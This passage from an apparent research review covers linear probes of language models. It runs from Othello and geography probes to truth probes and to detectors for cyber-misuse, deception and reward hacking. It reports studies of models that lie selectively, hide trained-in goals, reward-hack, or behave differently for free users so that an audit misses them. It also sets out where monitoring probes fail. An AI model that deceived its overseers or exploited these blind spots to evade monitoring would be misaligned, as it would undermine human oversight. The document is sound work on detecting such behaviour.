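Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player whose turn it is. Linear probes now worked almost perfectly.

| Labels | Type of probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
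| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The reason is simple algebra. For an occupied square, let $m$ be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $p$ be +1 if "I" am playing black and −1 if white. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

$$c = m \cdot p.$$

If the activation stores $m$ and $p$, a linear probe can only guess the colour, as in the earlier example where the label was "yes" when two numbers were equal, but a non-linear probe can find it by multiplying $m$ and $p$. About 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%. This fits the results of the two studies, where the linear probes for black and white scored between 75% and 80%. If Li and colleagues had used only positions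 with black to move, "mine" and "black" would have been the same label, and their linear probes would have succeeded.

"Linearly represented" therefore describes how activations relate to a chosen set of labels. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, yet this model represents only one of them linearly. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The neuron is linear in squared distance but not in distance, so whether a person calls the representation linear depends on which quantity they find natural.

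Researchers can also use this freedom to try labels until a linear probe works, so a good fit needs support from another test. Nanda and colleagues ran such a test by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at several layers. The table shows the average number of errors measured against the altered board.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient of the non-linear probe | Added linear direction |
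|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

They also found attention heads that alternate between the moves of the two players, which fits the new labels better than the old ones.

The model probably doesn't rely only on its board representation to find legal moves. In the second half of the game, the correct moves could often be read at an earlier layer than the full board. Edits to the board representation still worked in that half, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without an edit, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms work in parallel. Near the end, most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule might often be enough.

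However, a model may not use the board state that a probe can decode from it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the "mine" and "yours" probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello model. Reviewing such work in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) note that shallow models fail to use the board representation causally, while deeper ones use it in their middle layers. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learn the board's layout and that their board features are very similar.

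### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for coordinates in general language models, which have much more to represent than a model trained only on Othello. They ran newspaper headlines and the names of places, people and works through Llama-2 and saved the activation at the last token of each. Linear regression on these activations then predicted latitude and longitude for the places and dates for the rest.

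They measured accuracy with $R^2$, the share of variation that the predictions account for. For each item, they also computed a proximity error, the share of other items whose predicted positions are closer to that item's true position than its own prediction is. Random predictions would give 0.5. The errors below are for the 70-billion-parameter model, first with an ordinary split of the data and then with a whole block, such as a country or a decade, left out of the probe's training data.

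| Data set | R², 7B model | R², 70B model | Error, ordinary split | Error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
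| News headlines, publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Non-linear probes did hardly better, and often worse. For the 70B model, the largest gain in $R^2$ was 0.015.

Gurnee and Tegmark held out blocks because of a confound they describe. Suppose the model stores only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could still predict latitude by giving the direction for France a weight of 47, the one for Spain a weight of 40, and so on. The map would then come from the probe's training labels, even though the model had no geometry. Such a probe could not predict latitudes in France if its training data included no French places.

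Holding out a country from the probe's training data more than doubled the error for world places, but the error stayed well below 0.5. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes relative position, since features for larger regions could produce the same result. Holding out a decade raised the error much less, perhaps because the probe could interpolate from the decades before and after.

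Their tests of whether the model uses the information the probe finds were much narrower than the Othello edits. They looked for single neurons whose weights resemble the probe's direction, then set one such neuron in the 7B model to a series of fixed values. Three prompts, one each about a song, a film and a book, ended with "was written in 19". The predicted decade changed in all three cases.

They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and for each listed the ten contexts where this hurt prediction most. For one "space" neuron, seven of the ten words to be predicted were "Europe", "Western" or "Southern". For the "time" neuron from the decade experiment, only two of the ten were years, and most of the others were titles of songs or albums. The neuron may help narrow down titles by period, or it may do something else.

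Gurnee and Tegmark call the neurons very strong evidence that the model "makes use of" these features. Their experiments support a more limited claim, that a few neurons related to the probe's direction affect some predictions. Gurnee and Tegmark did not shift the model's representation of a city along the probe's direction and check whether the model then gave the right answers for the new location, which would have been the counterpart of flipping a disc in Othello.

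The choice of labels matters too. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) returns to the same data and fits smooth curves over the years that a linear readout of the activations should predict, instead of using only the year as the label. A model could arrange dates along a curve in activation space, and a probe for the year would then find only the part of the curve that rises steadily with time.

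### Four properties that go together with truth

A city's latitude is easy to look up, and few other properties of the city's name vary exactly with it. Truth is harder to isolate because, in ordinary data, a true statement is usually also one that the information stored in the model supports, one that people commonly make, and one that the model is about to call true. The table shows cases in which a statement has some of these properties but not others.

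| Statement and situation | True | Believed by the model | Commonly said | Model about to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fact, ordinary question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Familiar fact, model told to lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Popular myth that the model has learned to reject | No | No | Yes | No |
| Popular myth that the model has absorbed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obscure fact that the model never learned | Yes | No | No | No |

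A probe that reads any one of the four properties will do well on data like the first row. Researchers need examples like those in the other rows to find out which one it reads. The belief column is the hardest to fill in, because researchers can label a statement as true without knowing whether the model has learned it.

### Classifying true and false statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained and tested a classifier on 6,084 statements about six topics. They made most of the false statements by swapping entries in a table, which produced sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their classifier had three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe. To keep it from learning the facts of the topic it was tested on, they always trained it on the other five.

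At the best layer, the classifier's accuracy averaged 83% on LLaMA2-7b and 71% on the older OPT-6.7b, but only 54% on BERT's activations. On LLaMA2-7b, accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. Azaria and Mitchell suspect the models had read more about cities than about elements. If so, the classifier depends on what the model has learned, which is evidence that it detects what the model believes rather than what is true.

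In this test the model was reading sentences that other people had written, not lying as the title suggests. Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT write 245 sentences, about half of them true. On these, the layer that had worked best before gave 60% accuracy, and no layer gave more than 64%. The classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true. Raising its threshold, which was set using some of the new sentences, brought the best layer to 71%.

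Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the classifier may accept any sentence that seems plausible. Their data make this likely, because the classifier did worse on sentences the model wrote itself. False statements made by swapping table entries are usually implausible, so a classifier that relies partly on plausibility can reject them, but a model rarely writes sentences to which it assigns a low probability. The classifier may also have done worse because the model's sentences were harder to label. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

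The classifier's score depends on more than the probability the model assigns to a sentence. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", yet the classifier scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62. This comparison covers only a few hand-picked statements.

### Why negated sentences cause trouble

Negated sentences help distinguish a classifier that detects truth from one that detects plausible combinations of words. "Oranjestad is not a city in Aruba" is false, although "Oranjestad" and "Aruba" are a plausible combination. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that truth classifiers trained on affirmative sentences did not work reliably on negated ones.

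Later work by Bürger and colleagues (2024) offers an explanation, which Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, summarises. A direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes a general truth direction with one whose meaning depends on negation. Let $t$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $n$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation stores both $t$ and the product $tn$, which is +1 whenever the words belong together. On affirmative statements the two numbers are identical, so the labels give training no reason to prefer one. A probe that weights them equally computes

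$$t + tn = t(1 + n),$$

which is $2t$ for affirmative statements and 0 for negated ones. It gets every affirmative statement right and can only guess on the others. A probe that used $tn$ alone would be wrong on every negated statement. Adding negated statements to the training data solves this particular problem, because there $t$ and $tn$ always disagree.

### Searching for truth without labels

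Human labels are also a limitation when people do not know the answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a truth direction without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For each question $q_i$, they make a contrast pair: a text $x_i^+$ that answers "Yes" and a text $x_i^-$ that answers "No". "Are cats mammals?" gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises the average of

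$$\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. If $p(x^+) = 0.9$ and $p(x^-) = 0.2$, the loss is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. Two outputs of 0.5 give $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$. Swapping 0.9 and 0.2 leaves the loss at 0.05, so the loss does not distinguish a truth probe from a falsehood probe. Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation scored better on the test questions, and described a way to choose the orientation, in principle, without labels.

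Across five models and ten data sets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one answer. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt than theirs did. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

In one test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with questions and wrong answers to mislead the model. UnifiedQA's answer accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A footnote reports that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model instead of leading it to imitate the errors. This makes the result weaker evidence that the model's beliefs differed from its output. CCS also kept its accuracy only on the activations of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the question. In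 the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### What else satisfies the consistency test

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this argument fails for the loss itself. Take any property $h$ of the questions that is either 0 or 1, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term of the loss becomes

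$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0,$$

and the second is 0 because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is 0. A probe for whether a question contains an even number of letters would therefore reach the lowest possible loss.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a probe might not be linear and that training might not find it. The restriction to linear probes matters because the loss is low only when the probe gives opposite answers for the two texts of a pair. If a word in the question adds the same vector to both texts, it adds the same amount to a linear probe's score for each. A linear probe can therefore achieve a low loss only with a feature that flips between the two texts. Truth is one such feature, but so is agreement between the answer and something said earlier.

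They tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each pair had one version ending in "positive" and one ending in "negative", and the correct answer was the review's sentiment. When they added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, the accuracy of unsupervised probes at predicting sentiment fell to 50%. Many CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy, and these differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting values. By the argument above, they could do this only because the model's activations combined the added word with the answer.

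A more natural distraction had the same effect. The prompt included a character's randomly chosen opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues say their results are consistent with the probes detecting either what Alice believes or only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" matched.

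In a third test, Alice answered sample questions correctly except those about companies, because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give, while the other unsupervised methods mostly stayed correct. A truth probe might therefore detect a fifth property, the beliefs of a character in the text. Representing such beliefs would help a language model predict what people will write.

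CCS's accuracy may not come from its consistency requirement. Burns and colleagues found that taking the direction along which the contrast pairs' differences varied most gave 70.1% accuracy, almost as much as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracy alone would explain. This suggests that both methods find whatever differs most prominently within the pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, and that CCS implicitly relies on knowledge being the next most prominent.

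Farquhar and colleagues also credit Levinstein and Herrmann with finding that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Labels rule out "Banana", but the probe may still learn another property that always matches truth in the labelled data.

### A secret bit for allies and rivals

Jayabahu designed an experiment in which the true answer sometimes differs from the expected one. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite. In the main version, each prompt also assigns new letters to the two answers, for example K for 1 and L for 0, so that a probe can't succeed by reading the letter the model is about to output.

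For allies, the true bit and the expected answer are the same, so a probe trained only on prompts from allies receives the same labels whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or an answer probe. Jayabahu calls this ambiguity "perfect aliasing". The algebra is the same as for negation, with rivals in place of negated sentences.

The table gives the AUROC of final-layer probes on prompts from rivals. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a prompt with a true bit of 1 higher than one with a true bit of 0. Guessing gives 0.5, and an exactly reversed ranking gives 0.

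| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth AUROC, probe trained on allies | Truth AUROC, probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed in the prompt | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

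A probe trained on allies and rivals together recovered the bit perfectly in the first four models, so deceptive training had not removed the truth from them, although the first AUROC column alone might suggest that it had. The probe trained only on allies had followed the expected answer. For rivals, that answer is the opposite of the truth, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must sum to 1. Mistral's probe did follow the truth, but Mistral had not learned to deceive selectively and gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was.

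The choice of probe matters even when the model stays the same. For one version of the instructions to Llama, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that version with one trained on a different version. Both were perfect on held-out prompts from allies, but on the same prompts from rivals, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other had 0.986.

An AUROC of 1.000 shows that the bit is decodable but doesn't establish that the model believes it, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may be reading a stored copy. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes on Gemma could read a stated bit by layer 4, but in this version they stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later, which makes simple copying unlikely. However, no model in this version both answered allies reliably and deceived rivals consistently, so it does not reproduce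 the main result. The probes trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

### Interventions on truth directions

The probe scores don't show whether a model uses the direction a truth probe finds. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on some sets of true and false statements and tested how well they transferred to others. Probes based on the difference between the average true and the average false activation transferred about as well as other linear probes, but interventions along their directions had a larger effect on the model's answers. Probes with similar accuracy can thus find directions with different causal effects, as in the earlier example where the best probe used half of its weight to cancel noise.

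*Decodability is Not Causality* tests the direction found by Bürger's group in Gemma-2-9B, with the model instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers. The study also used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into 16,384 features. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the direction flipped 6.8% of the answers, while removing 16 aligned features that also strongly influenced the output flipped 12.1%. Removing 16 random features flipped 0.7%. The direction therefore has a causal effect, and removing the 16 influential features produces two-thirds of it.

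These influential features appear to carry information about truth, or about something closely associated with it. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is less lopsided than it looks, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements. The drop in accuracy, from 40.3% to 33.0%, is more informative. That net loss of 58 correct answers is possible only if at least 70 of the 86 changes were on true statements, yet fewer than half of the 710 "True" answers had been correct. If the features had merely pushed the model towards the word "True", removing them should have changed its answers on false statements at least as often.

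Jayabahu's steering experiments gave mixed results. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the direction from which the bit could be read perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. The added vectors were up to 1.35 times as long as a typical activation, so the edits were not obviously too small. In the reward-trained Qwen model, an even larger edit made 56.9% of the answers truthful when the bit was 1.

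In a model that deceived only when instructed to, steering with the direction trained on both groups produced between 36.5% and 52.4% truthful answers when the bit was 1, depending on the steering strength. With the direction trained on allies alone, the range was 16.1% to 92.9%. The allies-only direction was thus the better steering vector despite being the worse truth probe, which makes sense if it is closer to the answer the model is about to give. But steering adds the same vector whether the bit is 0 or 1, so even a large effect may only push the model towards one of the two answers. To show that the model uses the bit itself, an experimenter would have to reverse the stored bit in each prompt and see the answer reverse too.

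## Probes as detectors, from 2023

Most of the studies so far asked what information a model represents and whether the model uses it. From 2023, researchers also trained probes to detect when a model lies, cheats on a task or receives a request for help with an attack. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier of false statements was an early attempt. Such a detector needs a signal that accompanies the behaviour wherever the detector will run, but it does not have to explain the behaviour.

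The confounded toy model from the start of the report shows why a correlation may be enough for a detector. Its probe for b read a instead, but it would still be right about b 95% of the time, as long as a and b agree that often.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if it picks up only something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5% chance it believes it has some dangerous goal. A correlation can be enough for the weak hope, but Cooney and colleagues consider the strong one well out of reach for current methods.

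### From activations to an alarm

Probes also require little extra compute, because they read activations that the model computes anyway. Using a second language model to read and judge every conversation may double the compute if the judge is as capable as the model it monitors.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts labelled attack prompts, and harmless prompts came from ordinary traffic. The researchers also included harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known breach worked. They then ran each prompt through Gemini 2.5 Flash and saved the activations from a middle layer.

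A prompt of $n$ tokens has $n$ activations, but a detector must give one score, so the probe has to pool them. The simplest way is to average:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

An attention probe learns a second vector $q$ that decides how much each token counts:

$$f_{\text{att}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot h_m)}$$

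A third option takes the average over every stretch of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

The last step is to choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. Researchers often set it so that only 1% of harmless texts score higher. This share is the false-alarm rate, and the detection rate is the share of harmful texts that score above the threshold.

How token scores are pooled matters most when the harmful part is a small piece of a long text. Suppose a probe gives each of the ten tokens of an attack request a score of 4 and every other token −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens the mean is 1.5, but in a prompt of 1,000 tokens it is −0.95, and the probe misses the attack. The highest ten-token average is 4 in both cases. But taking the maximum causes more false alarms on long texts, because each stretch is another chance for a harmless text to score high. If one harmless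 stretch in 100,000 exceeded the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would almost always cause one.

### Misuse probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They tested the probes on very long prompts, which they made by surrounding attack requests with code from public repositories.

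| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, maximum over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
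| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first two probes perform reasonably well on short prompts but are nearly useless on long ones. A probe that takes the maximum of a moving average finds the attacks but flags one in seven harmless long prompts. A probe that uses attention within short windows avoids both problems without training on long prompts. An automated search, in which a language model rewrote and tested about 2,500 probe designs, produced a similar design. However, the windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such attacks.

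Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of detector. The probe's score is used alone when it is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the prompts in between. Sending 8% of the prompts to the language model gave a lower error than either detector achieved alone. The error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The paper also states that one new probe outperforms all the language models, but its main table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a lower error, 2.04% against 2.50%. The argument for using the probe is its cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower. Google has since used these findings in probes that monitor Gemini in real use.

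### Probes for deception

A misuse probe classifies the prompt, so anyone can check its classification by reading the prompt. The probe can be accurate whether or not Gemini uses the information it detects. Deception labels are harder to check because they depend on what the model believes. A model is usually said to lie when it states something it believes to be false.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built several probes to detect deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. The first was trained on pairs of texts that repeat the same factual statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. It used activations from all but the last five tokens of the statement. Because the statement is the same in both texts,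 any difference between the activations must come from the instruction. The second probe was trained on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The third used the difference between answering "Yes" and "No" to the single question "Are you being deceptive?"

Cooney and colleagues replicated the first probe, which averages its scores over all the tokens of a response. Its threshold is meant to flag 1% of the answers in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and replies. Goldowsky-Dill's group had reported that the probe caught 96% of the deceptive responses in a role-play test at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of each answer's average score. When they corrected the threshold,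 the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

This slip matters when short answers score differently from long ones. Suppose 98 harmless answers of 200 tokens score close to 0, and two harmless answers of 5 tokens score 3. A threshold slightly above 0 seems strict enough by token count, because the short answers hold only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, but it would flag both of them, or 2% of the answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that thresholds are unstable, and that a small change such as using a different layer can shift the detection rate greatly.

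Probes of this type did worse in later tests. Cooney and colleagues report that they performed close to chance in many settings of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, and did poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Do instructed lies stand in for other lies?

Researchers trained most of these probes on lies that the model had been told to tell. The lies that people worry about most would come from a model that acquired a goal in training and hides it. Nobody has a collection of those, so researchers train models to have a hidden flaw and call them model organisms. Cooney and colleagues made 13 from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some invent citations on AI safety, some assume the user is a woman, and some make deliberate mistakes in maths. All deny it when asked. To check that the denials were lies, they kept only cases in which the model's written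 reasoning showed that it knew of the hidden behaviour.

The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
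| Reads the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The first probe still tended to rank trained-in lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but the threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated them (balanced accuracy 0.52). The threshold's failure is more serious in practice because an auditor would have no labelled lies for setting a new one.

Lies can also arise under pressure, as when a model answers questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity correctly in neutral settings but wrongly when the context is harmful. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses such questions from Liars' Bench to test how well probes transfer. But when Cooney and colleagues had another model check these questions for Llama 3.3 70B, its judgment differed from the label on 34% of the supposed lies. If the check is right, a perfect detector would seem to miss about a third of them.

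Probes trained on instructed lies partly learn something other than dishonesty. In one test, von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes usually rated the false answer as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception, the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?", ranked answers backwards in other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe with added examples in which the instructions demand a false answer, and it passed all three of their tests for confounds. They expect that other confounds remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe also passed all three tests but failed badly when the model played characters such as a flat-earther.

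More varied training data may help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on up to 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds. In most, whether the final answer is a lie depends on what came earlier in the conversation, so it can be labelled without knowing what the model believes. Some of their probes read six layers and many tokens at once. They tested one of this type on seven of Cooney's organisms and one new one. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that fails at maths on purpose.

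These scores are much better than Cooney's, but a simple baseline did about as well. Asking the model whether it had told the truth and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also removed unclear cases, keeping only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning and honest denials that the monitor passed.

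Their best evidence on uninstructed lies comes from 90 politically sensitive questions put to models developed in China, which sometimes repeat false official positions. For every model except the smallest, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Here too, the test used only answers that another model had judged almost certainly false or fully truthful, leaving out those in between. Still, the prompts didn't tell the models to lie, so probes trained on instructed lies can learn something that carries over to uninstructed ones.

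### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task, for example by copying a known solution instead of solving the problem. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports it in 50% to 96% of runs for three open models on three common benchmarks. Goodfire subtracted average activations over simple synthetic code examples to find a direction that correlates with this behaviour.

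A probe built from such examples might detect only a coding style. Goodfire therefore searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activate the direction most. One was about computer makers who design machines to be fast only in speed tests. Another described an image-translation program that cheated by using an almost invisible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither passage contains code, so the direction responds to something more general than the synthetic examples, probably the idea of gaming a measure.

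The passages are evidence of what the direction represents, but they do not show that it distinguishes a model that is cheating from one that is reading about cheating. A programmer's request for help in preventing students from gaming a test might also trigger the probe. Goodfire also reports that its probes catch cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning miss, which is more direct evidence that the probes are useful.

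### One true alarm in a hundred

How good a detector has to be depends on how common the behaviour is. Take a probe with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 cases. In a million cases there are 100 bad ones, of which the probe catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is

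$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} = 0.0094,$$

or about 1 in 100. On a benchmark where half of the runs involve reward hacking, the same probe would be right in 99 alarms out of 100.

For half the alarms to be true in the rare case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. A tester would need about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

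Raising a probe's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the probe miss more of the bad cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified statements by AI agents, using transcripts from Gemini replayed through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, so if errors on different turns were independent, a harmless run of 50 turns would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm even at the stricter setting.

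Having a language model review the probe's alarms can help. If it also passes 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, the 10,094 alarms in the first example fall to about 90 true and 100 false, so nearly half are true. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. In the Gemini study, the windowed probe flagged 6.7% of the short harmless questions that resemble attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the same set. If both wrongly flag the same questions, the second check removes far fewer false alarms than in this example.

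### When the correlation fails

A detector can work without a causal account, but without one, researchers can't predict when it will stop working. The failure on long prompts was easier to understand because averaging dilutes a short signal by a calculable amount, and the problem mostly went away once Kramár and colleagues changed the pooling. Researchers don't understand what produces the signal for lies as well, so they find those failures by testing for them.

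New training is the most obvious danger, because it changes the model that produces the activations. The most direct evidence comes from Cooney and colleagues, who gave an ordinary Qwen model written instructions to assume the user's gender and deny it, the same behaviour they had trained into one type of organism. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on the instructed version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but worse on the trained one. Since the behaviour was the same, they attribute the drop to the training. They had trained a separate probe for each organism, so refitting did not prevent the drop. Probes of Goldowsky-Dill's type failed on both versions, so training was not the only cause of their failure. The comparison covers one behaviour in one family of models, but it is a reason not to assume that a probe remains valid after an update.

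A change of context can have a similar effect without any new training. Hollinsworth and colleagues made a model that steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies this when asked, but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers. When free users asked the same model about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of its responses, so an audit run from a free account would find almost nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different character for free users, and that this character in a sense does not believe it has the goal.

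If researchers knew which parts of a model produce the signal, and that a lie depends on them, they could check after each update whether those parts still work the same way. This check could still miss a second route to the same lie created by new training. Without such knowledge, researchers need new labelled examples of the behaviour, which are hardest to get when it is rare or hidden. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It trains a monitor on one harmless model and one trained only on reward hacking, then applies it to models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. This tests whether the signal remains after new training, but only for mixtures between those two extremes.

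### Natural language autoencoders

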